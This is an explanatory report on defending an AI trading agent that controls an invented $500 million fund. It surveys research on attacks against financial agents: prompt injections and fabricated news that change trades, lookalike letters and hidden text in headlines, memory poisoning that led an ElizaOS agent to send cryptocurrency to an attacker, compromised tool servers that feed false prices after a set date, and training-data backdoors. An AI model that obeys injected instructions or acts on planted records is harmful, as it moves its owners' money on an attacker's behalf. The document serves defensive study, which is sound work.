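# Defending an AI system that controls financial decisions against manipulation and theft

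## The example system, its attackers and what they want

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model with access to data, memory and tools that let it take actions, such as placing an order for shares. Automated trading is decades old, but older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent follows instructions in ordinary English, processes news as well as prices, and can respond to events that nobody listed beforehand. An agent that controls money is worth attacking because anyone who can change its decisions, or act in its name, may be able to profit.

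*SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself without needing a person to approve each one, and deals directly with outside systems such as exchanges. The survey grades autonomy from 0 to 3. At level 0, the agent advises and people act. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. At level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3, people set only the goals and constraints, and the agent runs the portfolio. The level matters for security because an attacker who fools a level 0 agent still needs a person to act on the bad advice.

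### Agents that already trade

The American retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts in May 2026. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. On the company's October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held more than $250 million in assets (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese translation). That averages about $1,700 per account across 150,000 accounts.

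Robinhood has since put agents inside its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a product for millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The agent can reach only the money in a dedicated account, and the customer approves every trade unless they switch that setting off. With approval on, Mao and colleagues would call the product a co-pilot rather than an autonomous agent. The 150,000 figure is therefore a count of people who have opened accounts for agents, and we can infer much less from it about how many let an agent trade alone. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have made similar moves, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

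Officials have mostly asked questions so far. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the letter covered correlated decisions and herding among agents at registered brokers. The legislators wrote that such trading "raises serious questions for investor protection", as Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reported. The "SEC inquiry" in the headline of Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) refers to the legislators' questions to the SEC, not to an SEC investigation of a broker. In mid-2026 the Bank of England also warned that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown.

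Nobody has settled who pays when an agent loses a customer's money. *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, reports Robinhood's position that hosting an agent is not investment advice and that an agent's suggestion resembles one from the internet or a friend. If that position holds, a customer may have little claim on the broker when an attacker tricks the agent.

### The path of one decision

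The example throughout is an invented fund with $500 million, twice what all of Robinhood's agentic accounts held in October. A level 3 agent decides its trades. The fund runs its own copy of a language model, so the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are on servers the fund controls. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

On a Tuesday morning the fund owns 200,000 shares of a mid-sized manufacturer at $40 each, a position of $8 million. A report appears that the manufacturer's largest customer has cancelled its contract.

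1. **Prices and news arrive.** One feed supplies prices and trading volumes. Another collects agency headlines, company announcements and social media posts. Anyone who can publish where the second feed looks can put words in front of the model, and an intruder at a data supplier could change the numbers too.
2. **Software assembles what the model will read.** It combines the new data with the fund's standing instructions and with memory, the stored records of past trades and conclusions. An attacker who can edit the instructions or the memory influences this decision and many later ones.
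3. **The model produces a decision.** Here it is to sell all 200,000 shares. Someone who tampered with the weights beforehand could have planted a different response to this kind of report.
4. **The agent calls an order tool.** This is ordinary software that turns the decision into an order and sends it to a broker. An intruder who controls the tool can alter the order, and one who has its password can send orders without involving the model at all.
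5. **The broker executes the order.** The shares go and about $8 million in cash comes in. A person who learned of the order early could have sold first, at the better price.
6. **Money leaves the fund.** That afternoon an investor withdraws $3 million. The agent can only request the payment. A separate signing service holds the keys and bank credentials, checks the request and releases the money. A thief has to deceive this service, steal its keys or win over the people who run it.

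Wang and Saxena write the first half of this path as a function in their study of fake news:

π(*m*, *x*) = (*α*, *q*, *tp*, *sl*)

Here π is the agent, *m* is the market data and *x* is the text. The output contains an action *α* (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares *q*, a price *tp* at which to take profits and a price *sl* at which to sell automatically to limit a loss. The paper's own test agent took 130 lines of code around a small commercial model and had no memory, which the fund's agent adds as a further input. The notation makes it easy to see one weakness, that the function receives the words of *x* with no record of who wrote them or whether they are true.

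Damage at one step can also pass through later steps that work exactly as designed. Mao and colleagues divided an agent's surroundings into layers, including reasoning, tools, custody of assets and settlement. They then checked each ordered pair of layers to see whether a compromise in the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second's own defences. They identified 12 routes, though they call some of them speculative for lack of direct evidence. In the fund, the simplest example is a signing service that checks only whether a request came from the agent. If an attacker has misled the agent, the request still passes that check and the payment goes out.

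### Manipulating, stealing and stopping

Security engineers usually sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people learn the fund's positions, the orders it is about to place, and the AI system's instructions and weights. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system, its records or the evidence it acts on. Availability means that the system works when the fund needs it.

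Manipulating the agent is an attack on integrity. If the cancelled contract was an invention, every component did its job on Tuesday and the fund still sold $8 million of shares on a stranger's say-so. Stealing the system is an attack on confidentiality. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, trading as before, and the fund may notice nothing. Stopping the system is an attack on availability: an attacker who blocks the order tool's connection during a market fall leaves the fund holding shares that it wants to sell. (Stealing the fund's *money* is usually an integrity failure, despite the word, because the thief needs a payment to go through that no authorised person wanted.)

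Achieving one of these aims can help an attacker achieve another. For example, a thief with a copy of the weights can privately test false reports until one produces the desired sale. A protection against one attack can also make another easier. If the fund halts trading whenever it detects a suspicious report, it protects integrity, but anyone able to post such a report can stop the fund.

### Who attacks

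We can't judge whether an agent is secure without a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Wang and Saxena wrote an unusually strict one for their fake news experiments. Their attacker can only post text in public channels that the agent's news feed collects. The attacker doesn't know the agent's instructions, model or weights, cannot change its code or training data, and cannot break into a major news agency. Wang and Saxena deliberately chose a weak attacker because if this one succeeds, stronger ones should do at least as well.

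In the threat model, the attacker has no capital and no broker account. Yet in the paper's example of a profitable attack, the attacker sells the stock short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back for less after the agent's sale has pushed the price down. Someone with only a social media profile could hurt the fund, but would also need a broker account and some money to profit this way.

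The fund has to plan for a wider range of people. The entries below are assumptions for the example, not measurements.

| Attacker | Access | Budget | Patience | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only post | Public channels that the news feed collects | Close to nothing | Hours or days | Cause a trade and bet on it |
| Criminal group | Stolen passwords, deceived staff, hacked suppliers | Up to what the theft should return | Weeks or months | Move money out, or demand a ransom |
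| Insider | Working logins and knowledge of the fund's checks | Little needed | Can wait years for a good moment | Money, revenge or a better job elsewhere |
| Competitor | The fund's visible trades, former employees | Large, but a lawsuit could cost more | Months | Strategy, upcoming orders, a copy of the model |
| State | All of the above, plus its own researchers and sometimes legal power over suppliers | Not tied to profit | Years | Money, intelligence or disruption |

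These attackers differ more in access than in skill. An engineer with permission to edit the agent's memory needs no clever technique. A rule that two news outlets must confirm a report may stop an outsider completely, but it will not slow that engineer down. The categories also overlap, since a criminal group can pay an insider and a state can employ criminals.

Not every attacker wants money, so a threat model that covers only thieves would leave some attackers out. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's government, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

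An attacker can use a compromised agent to carry out further attacks. Wang and Saxena treat this as a separate threat in their study of trading schemes. The attacker uses captured agents to make small trades in thinly traded stocks, and other programs and people react to the price changes. The fund's own losses may be incidental to what the attacker wants.

### What an attack is worth

Suppose a criminal group thinks it has a 5% chance of stealing $20 million from the fund. Its expected gain is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. A group that cares only about its average profit can spend up to that amount on the attempt, enough for months of work by several capable people. If the group keeps only half of the money after laundering it, that limit falls to $500,000, and the risk of prison lowers it further. States may attack without considering expected profit at all.

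The same 5% chance of emptying an average Robinhood agentic account is worth about $85, which is too little to justify months of work. Even if the two agents ran the same software with the same flaws, the retail customer might go untouched for years while the fund faced a professional attack. A good record on small accounts is therefore weak evidence that the same design can safely hold $500 million. The retail customer's safety also depends on attackers having to work one account at a time. If a single trick offers that 5% chance against 10,000 such accounts at once, an attacker can justify spending up to $850,000.

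The defender can make an attack less worthwhile by reducing both its chance of success and the amount an attacker can gain. If the signing service never releases more than $2 million without further checks, the same 5% chance justifies only $100,000 of effort from the attacker. Limits on orders similarly reduce what an attacker can gain through trading.

Unlike a thief, an attacker who manipulates the agent's trades makes money on their own position without taking the fund's money. Suppose the attacker has sold short $2 million of the manufacturer's shares, and the agent's sale pushes the price down by 3%. The attacker makes about $60,000 before costs. The fund, selling $8 million of shares at prices up to 3% too low, can lose up to $240,000. The fund therefore cannot estimate its exposure from the attacker's potential profit, and it has reason to spend more on defence than that profit would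 suggest.

### An attack or a bad trade

Agents can also lose money without being attacked. If the customer really did cancel and the manufacturer's shares rose anyway, the sale was a trading error. If a journalist misread a document in good faith and the agent believed the story, that was also an error, although an attacker could exploit the same weakness. A security failure requires someone with no authority over the fund's decision who set out to influence, copy or block it by illegitimate means. A planted report is a security failure even if the fund profits from it, and an attacker who got it through once can try again.

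The line between a design failure and an attack is least clear when many agents react alike. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which 400 agents used a model that sells when prices fall. With no attacker present, those agents deepened a crash the size of the one in May 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. This was a design failure, but anyone who knows that the agents behave this way can start the fall on purpose. Wang and Saxena therefore count steadiness under market stress as a security property.

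To tell the cases apart afterwards, the fund needs records of what the model read on Tuesday morning, where each item came from, what the model produced and what the order tool sent. Without them, a manipulated sale looks like any other losing trade, and a fund that makes thousands of trades a year has many of those.

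## False evidence and hidden instructions in what the model reads

The news of the cancelled contract reached the fund's agent as text, and the model had little other evidence. An outsider can exploit that by publishing a post that tells any program reading it to abandon its trading rules and sell. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model as data but is written to be followed as an instruction. The outsider could instead publish a false claim that the manufacturer has lost its largest customer. This is an information injection, which is false evidence that misleads a model without giving it any instruction.

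Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of words. Training teaches the model to give more weight to the fund's standing instructions than to a stranger's post, but nothing guarantees that it will. If the injection works, the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the fund's. An agent deceived by false evidence is still following the fund's instructions. For example, if the fund told it to sell when a company's prospects get worse, it may sell after reading a false report that they have.

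A filter can search incoming text for anything that addresses the model or mentions its instructions, because genuine news rarely does either. This search will miss a false story about a contract, because the story doesn't do either.

### Hoaxes that fooled people and older programs

False news moved markets long before language models began trading. In 2000, someone sent a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of storage-network equipment, through a wire service that distributes company announcements. Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena's study of trading schemes.

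When the Syrian Electronic Army posted its false report of explosions at the White House in 2013, some of the selling came from software that reacted to headlines automatically. It is unclear how much, and Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many of these programs took part. Both hoaxes came through channels that readers had good reason to trust, a commercial wire service and the real account of the Associated Press (AP).

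Researchers later found subtler ways to fool the models that predict prices from text. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an attack in which someone quotes an influential person's post and changes a word or two. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, generated fluent text that succeeded 93.4% of the time against financial language models such as FinBERT, which rates text as good or bad news. These attacks require the attacker to search for words that a model handles badly, whereas an ordinary lie does not.

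### An attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena measured how well ordinary lies work against a trading agent. Their attacker can only post in public channels. The agent traded 15 American stocks, one at a time. It received real prices, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices), its current position, the money available and news. They recorded its decision, added a false item to the news, and asked it again ten times.

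They defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of runs in which the decision changed. In the notation used for the path of a decision, where *A* is the false text and *R* the number of runs:

ASR = (1/*R*) × Σ 1[π(*m*, *x* + *A*) ≠ π(*m*, *x*)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ in action or number of shares, and 0 otherwise. A change in the stop-loss price alone therefore doesn't count as a success, but any change of action does, even one the attacker didn't want. As a control, the experimenters ran the agent 150 times with no false text, and its decision never changed.

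The main comparison used 3,750 runs with five kinds of false information and 3,000 runs with prompt injections. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 runs.

| Kind of false content | What the agent reads | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | One concrete event, such as an arrest or a resignation | 79.1% |
| Fake indicators | Made-up technical readings | 64.8% |
| Staged agreement | The same conclusion credited to several sources | 61.6% |
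| Selective evidence | A few chosen indicators, with a direction to decide on those alone | 52.5% |
| Mood | A claim that opinion has turned, without facts | 50.7% |

The average was 62%, compared with 14% for prompt injection. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the goal that a trading policy gives the model. They argue that false news fits this goal, while a bare command to ignore the policy conflicts with it.

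The gap is probably real, but its size depends on how the attacks were chosen, labeled and classified. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have. Excluding them raises the 14% figure to 16%. The experimenters also placed the added text under a label marking it as adversarial, which makes the 62% more striking. They later removed the label, but only for false news, so we don't know how much it weakened the prompt injections. The "selective evidence" items also contain an instruction, so they are partly prompt injections themselves.

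Two invented facts, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One was a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. Repetitions on the same stock are not independent, so the effective sample is 15, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate per stock is 78% to 100%. Placing a false item among as many as 240 ordinary headlines didn't weaken it in a test on three stocks. False items were weaker when they named the wrong company, and text written for one stock succeeded only 7% of the time when applied to another.

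#### Credibility cues

The way the text presented the claim mattered more than the claim itself. Deleting either the named source or the wording that marked the arrest as urgent cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the text still mentioned the arrest. Hedged wording cut the rate by 60–80%. Each of these tests used one stock and five repetitions, so the percentages are rough, but a fall from every run to none is hard to explain by chance. The agent responded to signs of a credible report, such as a named source, which anyone can fake and which it had no means of checking.

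#### What the agent was about to do

Fake indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held (made no trade), and 12% when it was about to buy. They can create a trade where the agent planned none, but they are much less effective against a purchase that the real indicators already support. Invented facts succeeded 69% of the time when the agent would have held and 100% when it was about to buy. Each stock was in only one state on the test date, ten about to hold and five about to buy, so differences between the companies may explain part of these results. Microsoft, a "hold" stock, was the most resistant of all, at 34%.

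A third state, in which the agent already owns shares, matters more for the fund, which already owned its 200,000 shares. The test agent planned to sell whatever it owned, so false news could not change its decision and the measured success rate was 0%. The test therefore did not measure how false news would affect an owner who intends to keep the shares.

#### Direction and money

In a separate test using 22 kinds of event, 87% of the 543 changed decisions went the way the attacker intended. In most of the rest, bad news stopped a purchase but did not cause a sale. False reports about regulators succeeded 67% of the time, while vague talk about market mood succeeded 26% of the time.

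An attacker can control a trade without causing a loss. Wang and Saxena tested the agent on two months of real prices, with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 borrowed. Each piece of false good news made it commit about $16,000. A daily campaign of such news left the account $1,309 better off on average, because prices happened to rise, and a campaign of false bad news cost it $309. Even when the account gained money, its owner bore the risk of a bet the attacker had chosen.

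### Newer models

The test agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. Wang and Saxena defend the choice by arguing that news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes and that retail customers want a low cost per decision, but the fund can afford a better model.

Five selected strong attacks changed GPT-5's decision 45% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. The invented arrest did not change GPT-5's decision on two stocks it had no plan to trade, but it did on three others in 33–100% of runs. Twelve strong false news items never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the text carried the adversarial label, but succeeded 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. Without the label, they succeeded 72% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These figures cover only three stocks, and the twelve items were chosen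 because they had worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

Their study of trading schemes comes closer to the fund's position. There Wang and Saxena gave three newer models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, 300 shares that they already owned. An unsourced headline then said that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna in 77%, and nearly every sale covered the whole position. (In the simulated market of the same study, a few hundred agents reacting like this were enough to crash the price.)

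The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes. All three models sold everything on a version of the Emulex press release, every time. On the AP post, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%. Their results were similar for a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on those two hoaxes, and in 307 of those 318 its response was that the item needed confirmation. On a fake Eli Lilly post from 2022, Gemini sold 97% of the time, DeepSeek 25% and Luna never.

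Luna's caution is the most encouraging result here, but Luna also sold on an unsourced accounting story. Gemini seemed cautious partly because it recognised a famous hoax from its training data, which won't help when an attacker writes a new one. When the AP post named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, Gemini sold in 96%.

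None of these tests covers the most capable models on sale in late 2026, but they show the weakness persisting across several generations of models from four companies.

### Other attacks through headlines and posts

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways people cannot see. They targeted a trading program that combined price forecasts with FinBERT's rating of the news on ten large American stocks. Without interference, the program earned 19.2% over 14 months. The attacker could change headlines about one stock on one day, and the researchers simulated each combination of stock and day.

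One version replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters. The program then failed to connect 99% of the altered headlines with the company, and the return fell by 3.7 percentage points on average. This attack makes the program miss true news, without using false claims or instructions. Another version used information injection hidden from human readers, adding negative words in a form that web pages don't display. It reversed the rating of about two-thirds of headlines and lowered the return by 3.2 points on average. In the worst case, each version lowered the return by 17.7 points. Much of that drop came from later trades, because one wrong decision changes how much money the program has for every decision after it. Some attacks even raised the return.

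An attacker can also manipulate a model through small edits to visible text. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that changes a number, a cause or a date in real financial news, rewrites the result to avoid detection, and learns which edits change the target's decisions. Tested against an agent trading Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023, it changed the agent's decisions on 16 days (26.67%). The attacker in this experiment could also plant a bias such as overconfidence in the agent's instructions, which someone who can only post text could not do. Without the planted bias, the rate was 23.33%. The attack lowered the agent's return only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other attack methods changed fewer decisions, and the agent earned more under them than with no attack.

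*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best challenge to the 62%-against-14% result. It reports attacks on a system in which several copies of a model act as analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager, using data from January to March 2026 on four large American stocks and Bitcoin. The attacker controlled a tenth of the incoming items. Fabricated news succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker wanted the system to sell and 19% when the attacker wanted it to buy. Instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded 30% and 24% of the time, but the differences could be due to chance.

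Na and colleagues tested a system in which several roles read each item before any trade, and they counted only decisions that ended on the attacker's chosen action, a stricter test than Wang and Saxena's. Both differences would lower the success rate for false news, but neither explains why prompt injection succeeded about as often. The claim that trading agents resist injected instructions but are misled by false news therefore rests on one simple agent without tools, and the fund should prepare for both attacks. Na and colleagues also found that the typical successful attack, by either method, did not change the portfolio's final value.

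### Can a check of the text catch a forgery?

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter cannot work as a defence against false news if it sees only the text of each item. A forgery can have the same text as a genuine report, so a filter that blocks the forgery must also block the genuine report, and a useful agent must act on genuine breaking news.

The premise about useful agents is true of a fund that makes its money by trading early. It is weaker for a fund that holds shares for months, which could ignore unsourced posts and wait for a company filing. That fund would sell later and usually at a worse price, but it would still be useful. The word "act" in the premise also covers partial responses, such as selling a tenth of the agent's shares after alarming news.

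A forged report can match a genuine one word for word, so a report's wording alone can't show whether it is true. Attackers may not need false information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which a rival shifted the prices that AI agents set by changing only how market data was presented, while leaving every number correct.

In practice, forgers leave traces that a filter can detect, at least until they learn what it looks for. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted articles among 17.4 million news items that small language models searched to forecast real events. One fabricated article moved 56% of the forecasts that could be moved across the 50% mark, though some of this effect was noise, because neutral articles also moved many forecasts. A language model had written the fabricated articles in unusually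 predictable wording, so a filter for predictable text removed all of them while discarding 5% of genuine news. Lu and Zhang then raised the randomness setting of the language model that wrote the articles. The filter now caught 31% of them, and the articles that got through still moved 67% of forecasts.

The step from premises to conclusion can be put more exactly. Suppose a filter blocks a share *c* of forgeries and a share *b* of genuine reports. However clever it is,

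*c* − *b* ≤ *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two groups of texts, a standard measure that is 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they follow the same distribution. As forgers improve, *d* shrinks towards 0 and the filter does no better than discarding reports at random. The credibility cues show what this means for the fund. A filter that blocked every urgent report with a named source would have stopped the invented arrest, along with most of the news worth trading on.

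The argument holds for a careful forger who imitates news that the agent can't safely ignore. Text filters are still useful against other attacks. Software can easily stop both of Rizvani and colleagues' attacks by converting lookalike letters to ordinary ones and deleting text hidden in web pages. A filter can also flag many prompt injections, because a command to the model is out of place in a news story. The fund can detect fake indicators by comparing them with its own price feed. But to check whether the contract was cancelled, the fund needs evidence from outside the text.

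### Provenance, corroboration and delay

Provenance is verified knowledge of where information came from, so a label alone is not enough. When Lu and Zhang restricted their forecasters to the 2,000 most frequent publishers, articles from obscure sites lost all effect, but the full effect returned when the same articles carried the names of approved publishers. Identical articles had the same influence on the models themselves whether the label named a major agency or an unknown blog.

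This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's finding that an invented arrest no longer affects the model once its source is removed. They interpret the difference as one between trading and forecasting, but the experiments also changed different things. Lu and Zhang swapped one publisher's name for another beside the article, while Wang and Saxena removed any mention of a source from the sentence. A model could easily respond to whether a source is named but not to which one, and it doesn't check the source in either case.

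Proving where a statement came from requires something an outsider can't copy, such as a digital signature or a filing in the SEC's own database. Requiring such proof would stop attackers who can only post, which is a large gain for the fund. However, early reports often lack it, even when they are true. American companies, for example, generally have four business days to report the end of a major contract. A signature also proves only who published a statement, not that it is true. The false AP post came from AP's real account, and the false Emulex release came from a real wire service. Wang and Saxena judge that all four hoaxes they replayed would probably have passed a check of the source label.

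*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that only one of the systems it reviews logs the steps from evidence to trade. A fund that discovers a false report can use such a log to find the other decisions that relied on it and any copies in the system's memory.

Corroboration, or waiting for a second source, depends on the sources being independent. The "staged agreement" attack, which put several invented sources in a single post, succeeded 62% of the time. Lu and Zhang tried a more careful method, in which the model made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. A single fabricated article then had almost no effect, but five, which outnumbered the genuine articles, moved 52% of forecasts. Counting sources helps only while the attacker controls a minority of them, and an attacker can easily publish more articles. Honest outlets can also be wrong together if one repeats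 another's story without checking it.

An agent can also check news against market prices. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent price behaviour to weigh against the news, which reduced the days with changed decisions from 16 out of 60 to 11. This should help least with genuine surprises, because recent prices don't reflect them. Prices can also mislead the agent if others have already sold in response to the same forgery, because the resulting fall will look like confirmation.

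Both provenance and corroboration take time, so the fund has to decide what delay is worth. Suppose that selling at once on a forgery costs it $240,000, the upper estimate for Tuesday's sale. Suppose also that when such news is true, the price drops a further 2% during a ten-minute check, which costs $160,000 on an $8 million position. If *f* is the share of such reports that are forged, waiting is cheaper on average when

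*f* × 240,000 > (1 − *f*) × 160,000

which means when *f* is above 40%. The fund can also sell half its shares immediately and check before selling the rest. If a sale moves the price in proportion to its size, selling half costs about $60,000 on a forgery, and holding the other half costs $80,000 when the news is true. With *f* at exactly 40%, the average cost is $72,000, against $96,000 for either selling everything or waiting.

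Wang and Saxena propose a rule like this, in which larger trades require more evidence and no single unconfirmed item can move more than a set fraction of the portfolio. They expect firms to adopt it before signed news, which needs infrastructure that nobody has built. They have not measured how well the rule works, and anyone who can post can distort the calculation behind it by flooding the feed with crude forgeries until *f* passes 40%. A fund that follows the calculation will then hesitate over true reports as well, which lets the attacker sell first.

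## Tampering with the model, its memory and its tools

A false news report misleads the agent only while the agent is reading it or relying on notes made from it. An attacker who changes the agent's records, tools or weights can distort its trades even when all the news is true. Most of these changes require access that outsiders lack, but two of them can start with a public post.

How long tampering lasts depends on what the attacker changed. A restart clears changes that exist only in the running program. Changes to the agent's files, outside tools or weights survive, because the agent rereads the files, reconnects to the tools and loads the same weights when it starts again.

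### A false account balance

Before it trades, the agent checks how many shares and how much cash it has. Someone who controls the software that returns those numbers can steer the agent without touching the news, the prices or the model. This requires access to the fund's servers or to its connection with the broker, so the likely attackers are insiders and intruders.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested this attack and several others on two types of agent. An adaptive agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, while a procedural agent always follows the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index over one month of past prices, with no trading fees. The researchers divided an agent into market information, strategy, portfolio records and order execution, and corrupted the first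 three of these components, one attack at a time.

To falsify the balance, they intercepted the agent's request for its holdings. They always told the adaptive agent that it held none of one stock, so it bought more at every decision. They always told the procedural agent that it held some, so it kept selling. Because the test allowed short selling, the procedural agent built a growing bet against the stock in a rising market.

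| What the researchers corrupted | Adaptive agent: return | Adaptive agent: largest fall from a peak | Procedural agent: return | Procedural agent: largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.81% | 2.33% | 0.91% | 1.59% |
| Instructions | 0.89% | 8.12% | 0.57% | 1.83% |
| Stored trade records | 1.88% | 3.41% | −0.17% | 1.74% |
| Reported holdings | 9.83% | 3.12% | −61.02% | 91.97% |

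The false balance raised the adaptive agent's return because the stock it kept buying went up. It also raised the agent's largest single holding from 39% to 63% of the portfolio. The procedural agent lost most of its money, but its cash balance increased because every short sale brings in cash, so anyone monitoring only the cash would have seen an improvement.

One month of returns is too little to show how much damage these attacks typically do. The procedural agent earned 5.83% when the researchers fed it false news, far more than it earned without an attack. The trades are better evidence, because both agents did what their instructions implied for the holdings they saw.

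Suppose the fund's agent has a target of 200,000 of the manufacturer's shares but reads a balance of zero each time it checks. After ten decisions it has bought 2 million shares, worth $80 million at $40 each, and is still buying. A restart corrects the balance if the false number exists only in the running program, but not if the attacker has altered the code that reads the balance. A restart doesn't reverse the purchases in either case. In TradeTrap the trade records stayed correct throughout, so comparing them with the agent's figures before each order would have exposed the attack.

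### False memories

Memory poisoning means corrupting the stored records that an agent uses to make later decisions. Yan and colleagues added invented trades to the files where the agents kept their positions. These entries recorded sales of existing holdings and the use of the proceeds to buy other stocks, with real prices and plausible times. In later sessions, the agents read them as their own history. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's from 0.99% (its unattacked result in this comparison) to −0.17%. The losses built up gradually, so a fund could easily mistake them for a month of poor trading.

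An attacker who can edit those files can probably edit the agent's standing instructions too. When the researchers reversed the buy and sell cues in the instructions, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47. At one point it had almost everything in a single stock.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that an attacker can plant a memory without breaking into anything. They studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million at the time. ElizaOS stores conversations from all users and platforms in one database.

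The researchers first messaged the agent on Discord, a chat service. The message contained an invented record of an earlier conversation and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked it on X to transfer cryptocurrency, the agent retrieved the false record and sent the money to the attacker's address on a test network. ElizaOS hid its wallet keys from the model, but the model could request a transfer without seeing them. A warning to treat outside text as data had stopped a simpler prompt injection, but it didn't stop this attack because the false record looked like part of the agent's own history.

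Patlan and colleagues then built a test with more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and 500 attack cases. False memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model they tried, while prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers put the false memories directly into what the model read, so the 55.1% figure applies only once an attacker has got them into storage. The two kinds of attack also used different introductory wording, which may explain part of the gap. The models tested are now old.

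Further training helped much more than warnings did. After training on examples of such attacks, a 14-billion-parameter model followed false memories in 1.7% of cases, down from 85.1%. Warnings in the instructions stopped only about 30% of the attacks. This comparison used single-step tasks, but most tasks in the benchmark required several steps.

In the fund, a false memory could change the bank account on record for the investor who withdrew $3 million. The agent would request the payment as usual, and a signing service that checked only who sent the request would pay the thief. False news can also become a false memory. If the agent notes a false report on Tuesday that the manufacturer has lost its largest customer, the note may still influence trades after the news feed withdraws the story.

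Restarting the agent doesn't help, because its memory persists across restarts. The fund has to find out when the attack began and restore a copy of the memory from before then. The attacker may also have changed more than the memory. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven published trading agents and found that two of them run code written by the model directly on the host computer, with no sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach). Someone who steers the model's output in such an agent may be able to edit the agent's files as well.

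### A compromised tool

Agents often access external data and services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Mao and colleagues describe it as the main way financial agents get market data and execute trades. An attacker who takes over a tool's server, or persuades the fund to connect to a malicious one, controls what the agent receives from it without breaking into the fund's computers.

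Yan and colleagues placed a compromised server between an adaptive agent and its sources of prices and social media posts. The server passed on real data until a set date, so a test before that date would have found nothing wrong. It then reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the server reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent did nothing because it reasoned as though it still owned the nine Apple shares it had just sold. The attacker did not plant this error, which the model made after the sudden price changes.

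A real broker would fill such an order at market prices. Based on the reported percentages, shares the agent expected to buy for $1,900 would have cost about $4,800, roughly twice its available cash. A fund that compares each purchase price with the quote the agent relied on could therefore notice a false feed after one trade, or sooner if the broker rejects the order.

Having the agent compare its sources wouldn't have helped, because the prices and the posts both came through the compromised server and agreed. Restarting the agent wouldn't have helped either, since it would reconnect to the same server. The fund has to disconnect the tool and then remove any conclusions the agent saved while using it. The fund can restore the agent's memory whenever it likes, but it may have to wait for the supplier to find the intruder.

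### Poisoned training data

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, selected data sets to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools. Anyone who publishes pages that end up in the pretraining data can influence the model long before the fund installs it. An attacker may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

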